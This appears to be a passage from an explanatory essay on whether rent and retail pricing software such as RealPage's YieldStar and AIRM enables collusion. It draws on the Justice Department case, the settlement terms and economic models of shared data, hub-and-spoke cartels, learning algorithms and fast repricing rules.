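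The term fits better when the paying customer is the one resisting. The 0% setting is a sales technique aimed at the client, and landlords cannot turn off revenue protection. When a client complained in May 2022 that the software was recommending increases despite a projected shortfall in leases, its adviser suggested that the client lower its occupancy target. Still, a large landlord has more options than someone trying to cancel a gym membership, since it has specialists who can assess the product and it can refuse a recommendation or change suppliers.

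The settlement also treats the software supplier and the employer differently. RealPage agreed with the Department of Justice that its products must not prohibit, discourage or impede overrides. But owners and managers may use the software to record why they rejected a recommendation, so a landlord can keep asking its staff for reasons.

### "Trust the science"

The government quotes internal RealPage training for AI Revenue Management. The training set out a plan to introduce auto-accept and build enough trust that clients would eventually let it run with very wide limits, or in other words "accept all recommendations". Advisers could therefore judge how much a client trusted the software from the client's auto-accept settings.

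RealPage also appealed to trust when it addressed competing landlords together. The Department of Justice alleges that at a user group meeting in April 2021, a RealPage economist urged landlords who used YieldStar to raise rents where demand was solid, be careful with concessions and "trust the science". At the next month's meeting, a RealPage employee reported that acceptance had grown by 11% in six months, and a representative of Willow Bridge, a large property manager, asked in the chat: "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" A smiley followed, so it may have been a joke. In the same discussion, another participant said the software was too slow for about a third of the buildings they managed, where they were charging more than it recommended. That participant was still using their own judgement to set higher rents.

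Landlords also had commercial reasons to trust the software. The news organisation ProPublica describes an early trial at Houston townhouses owned by the landlord Camden. Construction of a grocery store had closed the street behind them, and the leasing staff wanted to offer discounts. YieldStar suggested higher rents, and the townhouses rented for significantly more than the staff had expected. If a program corrects a pessimistic guess, a landlord can sensibly follow it and benefit without any rival's cooperation.

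But some of what RealPage called science was a human choice. According to the complaint, a prominent client asked why the software was comparing its building with others more than 100 miles away when there were suitable ones within five. RealPage answered that without the distant buildings, the client's property would be at the top of its market and it would be harder for the software to recommend increases. Someone had picked the comparison to leave room for higher rents, and RealPage's own client was misled when the result reached it as a recommendation. This is the clearest case in the complaint of laundering of judgement, which means passing a human choice through software so that it looks like a neutral calculation.

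### Hiding an agreement

Critics who say that pricing software covers for human decisions can mean several things. The most serious accusation is that competitors have agreed on prices and use the software to conceal the agreement. Maureen Ohlhausen (2017), then acting head of the FTC, asked the audience of her speech *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?* to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect confidential pricing strategies from everyone in a market and then tell them all how to price, an algorithm probably may not either. The FTC adopted the same principle in guidance for businesses in March 2024.

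The test suits the institutional view because it replaces the computer with a person. If the arrangement would still raise prices with Bob in charge, the computing was incidental. Ohlhausen contrasts Bob with a filling station owner who buys binoculars to read his competitors' signs from his office. The binoculars make it easier to follow rivals' prices, but the owner still decides alone, using information anyone could see. Pricing software can resemble either Bob or the binoculars. The comparison with Bob is nearly literal for RealPage, which employs people who review rents for competing landlords.

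The test does not settle what Bob may do if his clients can ignore him. Ohlhausen, Owings and Allen returned to the question in *What About Bob?* (2024) and called users' freedom to depart from the recommendation arguably the greatest factor in the legal risk. Their law firm represents a defendant in the RealPage litigation. They cite a federal judge who found that the renters had described aggressive monitoring of whether landlords accepted the recommendations, but no power to punish those who refused, for example by expelling them. The judge therefore declined to treat the scheme as price fixing that is illegal in itself. The FTC takes the stricter view that a shared starting price can be unlawful even if some participants charge less.

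The judge's point is weaker as economics than as law. In the earlier example, B's own price cut is enough to deter A, so a go-between without any power to punish can still help by giving everyone the same starting point and some assurance that the others are using it.

The record contains surprisingly little concealment. RealPage allegedly told clients repeatedly that "a rising tide raises all ships". One prospective client wrote to the company that he had always liked the product because it used other subscribers' private data, and called this "classic price fixing". Executives of competing landlords emailed each other directly about their renewal increases, without needing the software. However, RealPage claims that the user group meetings went unrecorded, and in late 2022, after press reports about its software, it added a warning to the presentations against discussing prices. That looks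 like ordinary caution after lawyers took notice.

People can also coordinate through software without thinking of it as collusion. Jeffrey Roper, one of YieldStar's main architects, had earlier run revenue management at Alaska Airlines. Alaska was one of eight airlines that settled a federal price-fixing case over a shared fare system. Roper told ProPublica, "We had no idea," referring to the legal implications. He also said he had tried to avoid collusion and the misuse of private data when he developed YieldStar.

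### Blaming the computer

Sellers can also blame software for an unpopular price. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham argue that people launder their agency when they use a technology to act for them and let it shield them from having to answer for the bad results. They treat agency laundering as a moral wrong, which requires someone to commit it.

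In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes a related arrangement, the "accountability sink", though nobody has to intend it. A rule or process determines the decision, so the people affected can't reach anyone able to change it. An example is an airline desk clerk who can only read out the policy. Davies worries partly that an organisation stops learning from its mistakes when complaints have nowhere to go.

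Some tenants describe leasing staff who deflect responsibility for rent increases. In a comment on the FTC's guidance, one reader wrote that the office staff say they have "zero control" over the rent that YieldStar sets. Another used to negotiate smaller increases with the leasing office, but had been told for years that the staff couldn't change what the algorithm set. ProPublica reports that Kaylee Hutchinson, a tenant in Boston, learned early in the pandemic that her rent was going up, and the staff insisted that the market rate was 6.5% above what she was paying. A few weeks later she saw a vacant apartment in the same building advertised for less, and moved into it.

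These accounts are anecdotes, and two are unverified anonymous comments. They are also hard to reconcile with RealPage's product, which lets the property manager override its price every morning. But the staff may have been telling the truth about their own position. A leasing agent cannot always override the price, and whoever can needs a reason that the model has missed. A tenant's difficulty in paying would probably not qualify. So the description of an accountability sink fits well. Whether landlords were also guilty of agency laundering depends on whether they wanted the software to absorb complaints, and the government's legal complaint contains little about that.

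Blame matters to the question of collusion if landlords keep rents down for fear of it. A RealPage executive, Andrew Bowen, said in 2021 that very few property managers would be willing to raise rents by double digits within a month "by doing it manually". He was promoting his company's product at a conference, so he had reason to exaggerate its influence. He also did not say why managers would be unwilling. They might be embarrassed in front of tenants or afraid of empty apartments.

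### Replacing the lenient employee

The record best supports another meaning, in which the owner uses software to replace the judgement of staff who are too soft on tenants. Roper told ProPublica that leasing agents were often peers of the people they rented to, and that there was "way too much empathy going on here". That was one reason he and his colleagues wanted to move pricing off-site.

The business results explain the software's appeal. After Camden adopted YieldStar in 2006, its tenant turnover rose by about 15 percentage points, but its revenue grew by 7.4%. Steve Winn, then RealPage's chief executive, told investors in 2017 about a company with more than 40,000 apartments that used to aim for 97% or 98% occupancy. With YieldStar it ran at 95%, and revenue rose by 3% to 4%. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't separate the software's effect from that of a rising market.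 But they show that executives knew about and approved a change of policy.

"Laundering" is a stretch here, because the owner wants higher rents, the property manager knows it, and RealPage advertises that it will help. The software does far more to override the manager's judgement than to disguise the owner's. The disguise comes later, when someone at the front desk tells a tenant that the computer decided. The override doesn't always succeed. Nicole Lott, who managed a building near Dallas, said that YieldStar recommended steep increases and that leasing slowed almost to a stop. She and her colleagues asked for a review, and the landlord ended up raising rents more gradually.

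Disciplining staff is lawful and is not in itself collusion, but another of Roper's remarks shows how easily the aim can widen. "If you have idiots undervaluing, it costs the whole system," he said, referring to people running nearby properties. A soft-hearted agent and a cheaper building down the road both help tenants by keeping rents down. An owner may overrule its own agent, but it may not arrange with its neighbours that none of them will undercut the others. The institutional view is strongest when one supplier trains, advises and monitors staff at competing landlords, because the same routine can discipline staff and stop landlords undercutting each other, and nobody in any single office has to notice the difference.

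RealPage disputes that its software dampens competition. The company told ProPublica that its products put a building's own supply and demand ahead of competitors' rents, and lower rents when demand drops. It added that landlords who set prices by hand typically phone competitors to ask about rents, which it called riskier. The point about phone calls is fair, and the government's complaint describes such calls as widespread. The calls also support the institutional view, because they mean landlords were already coordinating to some degree before they had capable software.

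### Taking the pressure away

Under the settlement, RealPage must stop offering auto-accept within 180 days of the court's order unless each landlord sets the limits itself. The landlord must also set the governor's limits, which must be equal in both directions, and the software may no longer cut the target number of leases. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, or its own employees for getting them to accept. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says that the rule on incentives promotes independent decisions by landlords.

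If pressure to accept the software's recommendations was raising rents, rents should fall once refusing is as simple as accepting, even though RealPage keeps its models. But the settlement also bars the software from using most of competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, so it would be unclear which change had caused a fall in rents.

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger competition enforcement, doubts that the changes go far enough. Its comment on the settlement describes RealPage as an alleged "algorithmic cartel manager" and gives an example in which RealPage recommends an arbitrary 20% increase to every client in a market. Each landlord, knowing that its neighbours have probably received a similar recommendation, can safely raise rents by 10%. No landlord in the example accepts the recommendation, so a low acceptance rate would not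 prove the software harmless. The national average acceptance rate, by RealPage's own definition, was only 40% to 50%.

The example counts against the capability view, because an arbitrary number needs no calculation. It also counts against the view that the written reasons and the advisers are essential, since it works without them. Each landlord only has to believe that the others got the same message and will act on it. That belief is fragile, because each landlord can still gain by undercutting the others.

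## The case that shared private data matter most

If one system receives all the signed leases of neighbouring landlords, none of them can undercut the others unnoticed for long. On the shared-data view, this keeps prices up even if the program is simple and landlords are free to refuse its recommendations. Most of the detail about such a system comes from untested allegations in the Department of Justice's complaint against RealPage.

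### What goes into the pool

Landlords who use YieldStar or AI Revenue Management (AIRM) allegedly send RealPage nightly data on every lease, covering the rent after discounts, the length of the lease and the features of the apartment. They also report how many people have visited or applied. Landlords who use any of three other RealPage products, for property management and analysis, supply the same kind of data, so the pool covers more than 16 million apartments, though YieldStar and AIRM price only about 3 million. RealPage also makes more than 50,000 calls a month to ask landlords about rents, occupancy and discounts.

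Anyone can collect advertised rents from listing sites. The pool adds the rents tenants agreed to pay, including renewals, for which landlords don't publish an asking price. These data shorten the detection delay. In the worked example, the required δ rose from 0.53 to 0.94 when sellers took ten periods to notice a price cut. A discount agreed privately with one tenant doesn't appear in the listings but reaches the pool overnight, so the required δ would fall back towards 0.53. Other landlords see only the range of rents at comparable buildings, not who gave the discount, so any response has to come mainly through the recommended prices.

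Landlords apparently valued the pooled data a good deal. One RealPage employee said several large landlords turned down a competing product even when its supplier offered it for free. Another employee compared software without lease data to a "Ferrari without an engine". These are salespeople's remarks, and they are consistent with honest forecasting as well as collusion, since landlords who don't want to collude also want to know the market.

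### From pooled leases to a rent

In AIRM's first stage, training, RealPage runs a machine learning model over millions of signed leases, applications and cards filled in by visitors. This produces parameters, which are numbers that describe how apartment supply and demand behave. RealPage usually repeats the training three or four times a year and applies the parameters to all its AIRM clients, with some differences depending on their property management software. YieldStar, the older program, has no training stage.

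The complaint compares the parameters to the coefficients in a regression. A regression fits a formula to past data, for example one that predicts applications from the rent and the month, and each coefficient measures how much one factor matters. Once the coefficients are known, a forecast takes only a few multiplications. Fitting them also takes little computing power. An ordinary regression on ten million leases with fifty characteristics each needs about 25 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a minute. AIRM's models may be more elaborate, but the government makes much the same accusation against YieldStar, which doesn't use them.

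To price each floor plan, both programs then pick peers, which are nearby buildings with similar floor plans and similar rents over time. Landlords can ask RealPage to change the list. The software calculates a smoothed minimum and maximum rent from the peers' signed leases. The minimum is the hard floor described earlier, while the maximum is a soft ceiling that recommendations may exceed.

The software also forecasts how many leases the building should have signed by now. To do this, AIRM applies its parameters every night to the building's own records and predicts vacancies and applications. If a building has too little history, the software uses the private records of a similar one, called a "surrogate". One of the country's largest landlords uses surrogates at over 80% of its properties. If leasing is ahead of or behind the forecast, the software recommends a new rent. Even if leasing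 is on target, it recommends an increase when the peers' minimum and maximum have risen.

The size of the change depends on an estimated demand curve, again based on peers' leases as well as the building's own. Suppose a landlord has eight apartments to fill at $1,900, and the cheapest peer charges $1,850. The curve predicts six leases at the current rent and one more for every $50 off. Filling all eight would require a rent of $1,800, but the floor keeps the recommendation at $1,850, so one apartment stays empty.

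After the manager enters a rent for the floor plan, the software sets a price for each apartment based on its view, how long it has been empty and the length of the lease. If too many leases would end in the same month, the software charges more for the term that ends then, to steer tenants towards a slightly longer or shorter one. It never lowers the rent for a term that ends in a quiet month. With a setting called "market seasonality", the software also counts the leases due to expire at competing buildings. One of the largest landlords has this setting on at 98% of its properties.

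This last adjustment applies whether or not the manager accepted the recommended rent, so a landlord could refuse every recommendation and still charge rents that depend partly on competitors' private data. This is the clearest sign in the complaint that the data can affect rents without any pressure to accept recommendations. The government doesn't estimate the size of the effect, which may well be small next to a change in the basic rent.

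Users of LRO, which RealPage bought in 2017, enter competitors' rents themselves each week, from public websites or from conversations with the competitors. A small number subscribe to AutoComp, which supplies rents and occupancy gathered by RealPage's call centres. In a 2018 training deck, RealPage explained to clients why it would not simply update the rents of competitors who also used LRO: "That could be considered price collusion, and it's illegal." The company seems to have worried about where the data came from, not about the calculation. Still, LRO users who phone competitors also obtain unpublished figures, though these are older and less complete than the nightly feed, and the competitors can lie.

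### What competitors gain by exchanging information

Economists studied information exchange long before pricing software existed, because trade associations were already sharing data among competitors. To see the basic effect in the worked example, suppose the 100 in A's demand formula is instead 120 half the time and 80 the other half, and only A knows which. B's stays at 100. B charges 33.3 throughout, and A charges 38.3 when its demand is strong and 28.3 when it is weak.

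Suppose B learns about A's demand before setting its price. When A's demand is strong, B expects A to charge more and raises its own price to 34.7, which lets A charge 38.7. When A's demand is weak, B lowers its price to 32 and A lowers its price to 28. The two prices now move together, but each seller's average price is still 33.3, and neither seller's profit rises by even half a percent. Sharing information gains the sellers very little here as long as each still sets its price to maximize its own profit.

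Sellers do not always want to share private data. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) cites two results from 1986 for two sellers who compete on price. Sakai showed that each does best to reveal its private demand, and Gal-Or showed that each does best to conceal its private costs. A seller with strong demand gains a lot from a rival's price increase, so it wants the rival to know that demand is strong. If a seller revealed that its costs were high, its rival would raise its price just when the seller earns little on each extra sale.

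Both results assume that the sellers commit to honest disclosure in advance. Dai and Merotto instead study sellers who already know their own costs or demand, report them privately to a go-between and receive recommended prices. A seller can lie to the go-between or ignore the recommendation. Each seller wants its rivals to charge more, so it is tempted to report whatever would raise their prices. An arrangement can make honest reporting worthwhile only if the private information is about demand, not costs, and the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. A seller with very weak demand will then admit it, accepting lower prices from its rivals in exchange for learning something about them.

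RealPage's nightly feed removes this difficulty because the company takes lease data straight from landlords' databases, and landlords agree to the feed before knowing next month's demand. Dai and Merotto compare that arrangement with voluntary reporting and find that, whenever sharing can help the sellers at all, they can earn more together by giving the go-between access in advance. An automatic feed can provide that advance access without sophisticated software, while phone calls between competitors cannot.

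A common supplier also gives competitors similar predictions. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms that use algorithms to estimate what each customer would pay. The more closely the firms' predictions agree, the more likely consumers are to pay high prices, even if neither firm meant to coordinate. AIRM prices apartments, not individual customers, but its clients share parameters in much the same way.

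### What a supplier would want the program to do

So far each seller has maximised its own profit, but a supplier that writes one program for both can maximise their combined profit with a small change to the algebra. In the worked example, each time A raises its price by 1, one of its customers goes to B. A ignores B's gain when it maximises its own profit, so its best price satisfies 100 − 4*a* + *b* = 0. A program that maximises combined profit counts that customer as worth *b*, so the condition becomes 100 − 4*a* + 2*b* = 0. The same change applies to B, and both prices are then 50.

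If the program gives the other seller's profit a weight *w* between 0 and 1, it recommends a price of 100/(3 − *w*). With a weight of one half, the price is 40. To calculate this price, the program needs an estimate of how readily customers switch between the two sellers, which pooled sales records can provide.

A supplier might even recommend 50 by mistake. If A's and B's prices have always moved together, their records show each seller losing one sale for every price increase of 1, when a seller raising its price alone would lose two. A program that treated 100 − *p* as A's own demand curve would then recommend 50, even if nobody had programmed it to consider B's profit. This risk grows as more neighbouring buildings follow recommendations from the same software, because their rents then seldom move separately. How serious it is at RealPage would depend on how the company separates the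 effects of a building's own price changes from those of its neighbours'.

It is less obvious that a supplier would choose to recommend 50. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, considers a supplier that wants only to earn as much as it can from licences. For a flat fee, it offers two competing sellers a program that adjusts prices to changes in demand that they cannot track themselves. A seller will pay at most the difference between its profit with and without the program, given what its competitor does.

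That difference rules out the high price. If the program recommends 50 and both sellers use it, each earns 2,500. But a seller that refuses the program while its competitor charges 50 can charge 37.5 and earn 2,812.5, so the supplier would have to pay sellers 312.5 to use the software. At an average price of 33.3, a seller can no longer gain by refusing the program and undercutting it.

The supplier instead earns its fee from changes in demand. Suppose the 100 in both sellers' formulas becomes 120 on half of the days and 80 on the other half, and a seller without software cannot tell which kind of day it is.

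| Who sets the prices | Weak day (80) | Strong day (120) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers without software | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Sellers with software of their own design | 26.7 | 40 | 33.3 |
| A supplier that maximises licence fees | 23.3 | 43.3 | 33.3 |
| A supplier that maximises the sellers' joint profit | 40 | 60 | 50 |

A seller that uses the supplier's program earns 2,322 a day on average, against 2,222 for one that refuses it, so the supplier can charge up to 100 a day. The average price is unchanged, but customers are worse off than if each seller had designed its own software, because prices are higher on the days when they buy most. According to Harrington, this harm is greater when the sellers' products are more alike.

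In that model, users cannot change the program's prices. In *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, Harrington and Ortner (2025) let users override those prices in a market where many sellers compete repeatedly. Users are then tempted to charge less than the recommended price on strong days and more on weak days. The supplier deters this by threatening to cut off anyone who departs from its recommendations. Average prices still stay at the competitive level, but they swing more widely when sellers care more about future profits.

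This conclusion helps companies accused of collusion, and Harrington discloses that a defendant in related litigation had retained him, although no interested party funded or reviewed the paper. Anyone can check the logic with the numbers above, but it assumes that sellers can do without the software and that the supplier's income does not depend on their profits. Harrington warns that a supplier paid according to competitors' profits could in effect manage a cartel.

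The result also changes if the supplier and its clients have agreed to raise prices. In Harrington (2026), *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, the supplier is a better go-between than a manufacturer that suggests retail prices. It can tailor the collusive price to each submarket, it sees almost every departure from that price because clients send it their prices, and it can withdraw its service from clients that cheat.

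*Hub‐and‐Spoke Collusion With a Third‐Party Pricing Algorithm* presents a formal model in which a program that responds better to demand also supports a larger markup, because a seller that leaves to undercut the others loses the program's help. With the demand figures in the table, a supplier that gave the program away could raise the average price to about 42.8 before either seller would do better without it. If demand swung between 60 and 140, the supplier could set the prices that maximize joint profit, 30 and 70. A seller would earn 2,900 by using the program and only 2,812.5 by refusing it and undercutting. The capability view and the shared-data view overlap here, since forecast quality depends on both the method and the data.

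These models suggest a way to tell the two kinds of supplier apart. According to the summary of Harrington's test in Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, if there is an agreement, the average price the program recommends should rise as more competitors adopt it, and adopters should charge more than non-adopters. Without an agreement, the average recommended price should not depend on how many competitors adopt the program.

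But Harrington's supplier observes demand better than its clients do, so his models do not isolate the effect of competitors' private data. Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026) isolate it in *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* by comparing programs that may respond to changes in a rival's own demand with programs that may not. Using the rival's data makes prices respond more to both sellers' demand and move together more closely, especially if one supplier designs the program for everyone. It also harms consumers more under a common supplier than when each firm designs its own software. Total welfare, the sum of sellers' and consumers' gains, falls under the common supplier and rises under independent design. These results are the strongest theoretical support for the shared-data view, but they also qualify it, because the effect of the same data depends on who designs the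 program.

### Whether pooled data can help competition

Plaintiffs often argue that no company would give confidential data to a supplier that also serves its competitors unless it knew that they were doing the same. Harrington disagrees. A supplier can improve a client's prices whatever the competitors do, because it has expertise as well as data, and a client that sees only its own recommended prices can learn almost nothing about anyone else's records. The first point is good, but the second fits RealPage less well, since its clients can also see a chart of the minimum and maximum rents that their peers achieved.

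The Cato Institute (2026) argues that algorithmic pricing makes prices more accurate and responsive, which attracts new suppliers and so strengthens competition. Responsive prices can also fall. In the table, the licence-seller's program charges 23.3 on weak days, when a seller without software would still charge 33.3. Similar price cuts in a slump would help tenants looking for an apartment and leave fewer apartments empty. However, RealPage's guardrails allegedly stopped its programs from passing on some of the price cuts that the data supported.

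Better forecasts can also weaken a cartel. Suppose A and B charge the prices that maximize their joint profit, 40 and 60. Undercutting gains A 450 on a strong day and 200 on a weak one, while retaliation costs A the same either way. If A can tell which day it is, it will wait for a strong one to undercut. If undercutting returns both sellers permanently to the competitive prices of 26.7 and 40, deterring A takes a δ of 0.61, compared with 0.53 when demand never changes.

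A supplier running a cartel can respond by telling its clients less. Harrington and Ortner cite work by Sugaya and Wolitzky in which such a supplier recommends the same price across a range of days with strong demand, so that clients cannot pick the best moment to cheat. A cartel would therefore do better if its supplier pooled everyone's data but shared only part of what it learned, rather than all of it.

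The same information can increase both efficiency and coordination. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies Australian grid batteries, many of which use bidding software from the same few suppliers. After a July 2025 reform made public how much energy the batteries were storing, operators timed their sales better. Bids by batteries with the same software supplier also moved more closely together, even when rival companies owned them. Because this information was public, a ban on sharing private data would not have prevented the closer movement in bids.

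Such cases complicate any rule that targets only data. *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (Harrington, 2025) argues that proposed remedies neglect the real benefits of these programs and may not prevent the harm. In the worked example, a data ban could fail because a supplier that knows roughly how customers switch between A and B can recommend 50 to both without another private figure from either. The supplier might estimate that switching from published prices and a survey.

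Comparing two RealPage products would test more directly how much the pooled data matter. YieldStar uses pooled lease data, while LRO mostly uses rents that landlords type in. If the pooled data raise rents, buildings on YieldStar should charge more than similar buildings on LRO in the same neighbourhood, and the gap should be wider where the pool covers more of the competing apartments. However, landlords choose their software, and those who paid for YieldStar may already have been more eager to raise rents.

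## How much computing it takes to keep prices high

Landlords who share a pricing software supplier need little computing, since a laptop can fit a regression to ten million leases. Self-learning programs take hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices, but they spend most of that time waiting for customers to respond and almost none calculating.

### The table and the calendar

In the founding experiment, each program keeps a table of 3,375 numbers, which takes up about 27 kilobytes. Each period, the program reads one row and updates one cell. If a shop changed its price once a day, a clerk could update the table by hand.

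Calvano and colleagues found that sessions took 850,000 periods on average to settle when learning and exploration were set to the middle of the ranges they tested. Sessions took about 400,000 periods with limited exploration and several million with very extensive exploration. Simulating one period takes roughly a hundred arithmetic steps, so 850,000 periods need about 85 million, which a laptop can do in less than a second. The researchers report a few seconds of processor time per session.

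In a real market, a period has to last long enough for customers to react to the new prices. The table converts periods into time. It also covers the faster program that Frick tested and pairs of trained programs that have to adapt to a new rival. Adapting took less than a tenth of the original learning time.

| Each seller sets a price | Learning from scratch (850,000 periods) | Frick's program (50,000) | Adapting to a new rival (up to 85,000) |
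|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 2,300 years | 137 years | 230 years |
| Once an hour | 97 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Once a minute | 19 months | 5 weeks | 2 months |

The programs therefore need very little computing power, and are limited by how much experience they can get in the market. The table overstates the wait somewhat, because the programs start to raise prices long before they settle.

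Frick explains why Q-learning needs so many periods. Trying each of the 3,375 cells 20 times at random would take only 67,500 periods. But a program can't learn to collude with a rival that is choosing prices at random, because such a rival never punishes an undercut. The programs therefore can't learn to collude until both have mostly stopped experimenting.

Real customers would slow the learning further. In the basic simulation, a given pair of prices always produces the same profit. Suppose instead that customers in the worked example arrive independently, so that a seller makes 50 sales on average when both charge 50, and 60 when both charge 40. Average profit is 2,500 at a price of 50 and 2,400 at a price of 40, but profit in a single period typically differs from its average by more than 300. A seller would need about 90 periods at each price to be reasonably sure which one earns more.

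Frick's program saves time by revising its estimates for neighbouring prices along with the one it has just charged, but it colludes much less. Its average profit gain was about 30%, against 85% for Q-learning in the same market. Two sellers picking prices at random from the permitted range would have gained at least 40%. Where undercutting was still profitable, the benefit was usually only hundredths of a percent. Frick also tried another method, which reached gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods, or seven months at one price an hour. But it charged high prices whatever the rival did, so a rival could have undercut it without retaliation.

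Firms can avoid most of the wait by training a program in a simulation, where 850,000 periods pass in seconds. Calvano and colleagues compare this to AlphaGo, which played Go against itself for several weeks before it faced professionals. Almost everything a program learns this way carries over to real opponents in a board game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but a pricing program has to readjust to each new rival. A software supplier with records from many competitors could build a more realistic simulation, so pooled data might replace some of the experience a program needs in the real market.

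It is also unclear how many firms face this wait. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in actual pricing.

### A rule that copies the rival's price

A program can keep prices high without learning anything. Suppose A's software instantly matches B's price. B sells 100 − 2 × its own price + A's price. Because the two prices are always equal, this simplifies to 100 − B's price. At a price of *p*, B's profit is *p* × (100 − *p*), which is largest at 50, the price that maximizes the two sellers' joint profit.

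Choosing 50 is in B's own interest even if B ignores future profits, so the earlier condition on δ no longer matters. A doesn't need to know the demand formula or the joint-profit price, because B finds that price while trying to maximise its own profit.

The rule depends on speed. Suppose B sets its price once a day, customers arrive evenly, and A matches after a delay. Let *s* be the share of the day during which the prices are equal. Before A reacts, A is still charging yesterday's price, which was also B's. A seller that looks no further than today therefore maximises

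*p* × [(1 − *s*) × (100 − 2*p* + yesterday's price) + *s* × (100 − *p*)].

The price stops changing from day to day when it reaches 100/(3 − *s*).

| A matches after | Share of the day with equal prices | Price both end up charging |
|---|---|---|
| A full day | 0 | 33.3 |
| 12 hours | 0.5 | 40 |
| 1 hour | 0.96 | 49.0 |
| 15 minutes | 0.99 | 49.7 |

This is the same formula as for a supplier's program that gives the rival's profit a weight of *w*. Matching for half of the day raises prices as much as a shared program that counts each dollar of the rival's profit as 50 cents. Reducing the delay from an hour to 15 minutes raises prices very little, so the software only has to be much faster than the rival.

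B must also understand the rule, or at least behave as if it did. Suppose both sellers start at 50 and B wrongly assumes that A's price will stay the same. B cuts to 37.5, A matches, B cuts to 34.4, A matches again, and the same software soon brings both sellers to the competitive price of 33.3.

B can discover the rule without knowing that A uses software. If B starts at 33.3 and tries a slightly higher price, it loses one sale for each unit it adds to the price instead of two, because A raises its price as well. B can then see from its own records that it should keep raising its price. If B changes its price each time by a fifth of the estimated slope of its profit, the price goes from 33.3 to 40, 44, 46.4, 47.8, 48.7 and 49.2. Six price changes are enough in this example, though random demand would slow the process. B has to wait for A to react before judging each result, or it will measure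 the wrong slope.

Even a rule that always undercuts can raise prices. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose software always charges $3 less than a rival. If A does this in the worked example, B's sales equal 97 minus its own price, so B does best by charging 48.5, and A charges 45.5. A earns 2,616, more than its half of the joint maximum, and B earns 2,352, still more than it would earn under competition. B has no reason to try to undercut A, because A's software would always go $3 lower.

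### Faster sellers and slower ones

Real online shops often change their prices at different speeds. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two changed prices within the hour, one once a day, and two once a week, early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed their prices. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

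As in the earlier example, where A reprices weekly and B within minutes, the slower seller charges more. But the gap in that example is only about 5%, and a shop's reputation or delivery terms could explain part of a 30% difference. To estimate the effect of the technology, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of competition to the data and compared it with a simulated market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously. The differences in speed raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These figures depend on the model being right about how the retailers compete.

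Prices can stay high without collusion, and fast repricing software is cheap. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown cite a provider that charges $79 a month for hourly repricing and $249 for a service that reacts to competitors within 90 seconds.

Prices can rise much further if the faster seller also commits to a pricing rule. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), Brown and MacKay analyse a market in which one seller has such software and its rival maximises only its current-period profit. In their example, the competitive price is 1 and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.

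| What the software provides | Price of the seller with software | Rival's price |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Instant reaction only | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 |

Commitment here means that the seller cannot reprogram the software whenever doing so would be profitable. A seller with both advantages sets a target price for its rival and threatens to undercut if the rival charges anything else. In the worked example, A could program its software to charge 49 if B charges 53, and otherwise to charge the most profitable response to B's price. B earns 2,279 if it charges 53. Its best alternative is to charge 35.7, which earns it 2,232. When B charges 53, A earns 2,695 and buyers are worse off than if both sellers charged 50.

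While B charges 53, A could briefly earn more by cutting its price to 38.25, but B would stop complying if it expected that. The software helps prevent such a cut because A rarely changes the software. A person who reacted quickly and never wavered could hold to the same pricing, but a manager who watches a rival all day might find it hard to pass up the extra profit.

Brown and MacKay call this coercion, because the rival only chooses the least bad option. The result is stronger than those of most collusion theories, since the rival doesn't have to be patient or cooperative. Even with ten slower rivals instead of one, software that combines instant reaction with full commitment keeps prices 18% above the competitive level.

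The rule in the table requires the rival to know what will happen if it deviates. Brown and MacKay substitute another rule for a rival that knows only its own prices and profits. This rule moves the fast seller's price in proportion to the rival's. A rival that learns by small experiments ends up at the competitive price of 1 if neither seller is faster, at 1.33 if the fast seller's reaction applies for half of each period, and at 1.73 if the reaction is instant. Brown and MacKay report that their simulations converge rapidly.

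### Simple rules among real sellers

According to Brown and MacKay, the economist Leon Musolff found that third-party sellers on Amazon show some commitment to pricing rules like these, including rules that undercut a rival and then reset to a higher price. Without the reset, sellers who undercut each other would end up at the lowest price either will accept.

A calculation based on the market in Hillenbrand and colleagues' laboratory experiment shows how much a reset can raise prices. Sellers take turns choosing a price from 2 to 10, they have no costs, and the cheaper one makes the only sale. The competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers, using only settings that the dashboard already offers, set their repricers to undercut the other by 1 and to jump to 10 when they can go no lower. The price buyers pay then falls from 9 to 2, stays at 2 for one more period while one seller resets, and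 starts again at 9. It averages 5.1, more than twice the competitive price.

Sellers who match each other do better still. If both start at 10 and copy the other's last price, the price stays at 10 as long as they run the software. Hillenbrand and colleagues calculated the profits for all pairs of the 67,068 strategies and found that every price from 2 to 10 can be stable, meaning that neither seller gains by switching strategies. The software therefore makes high prices possible but does not guarantee them.

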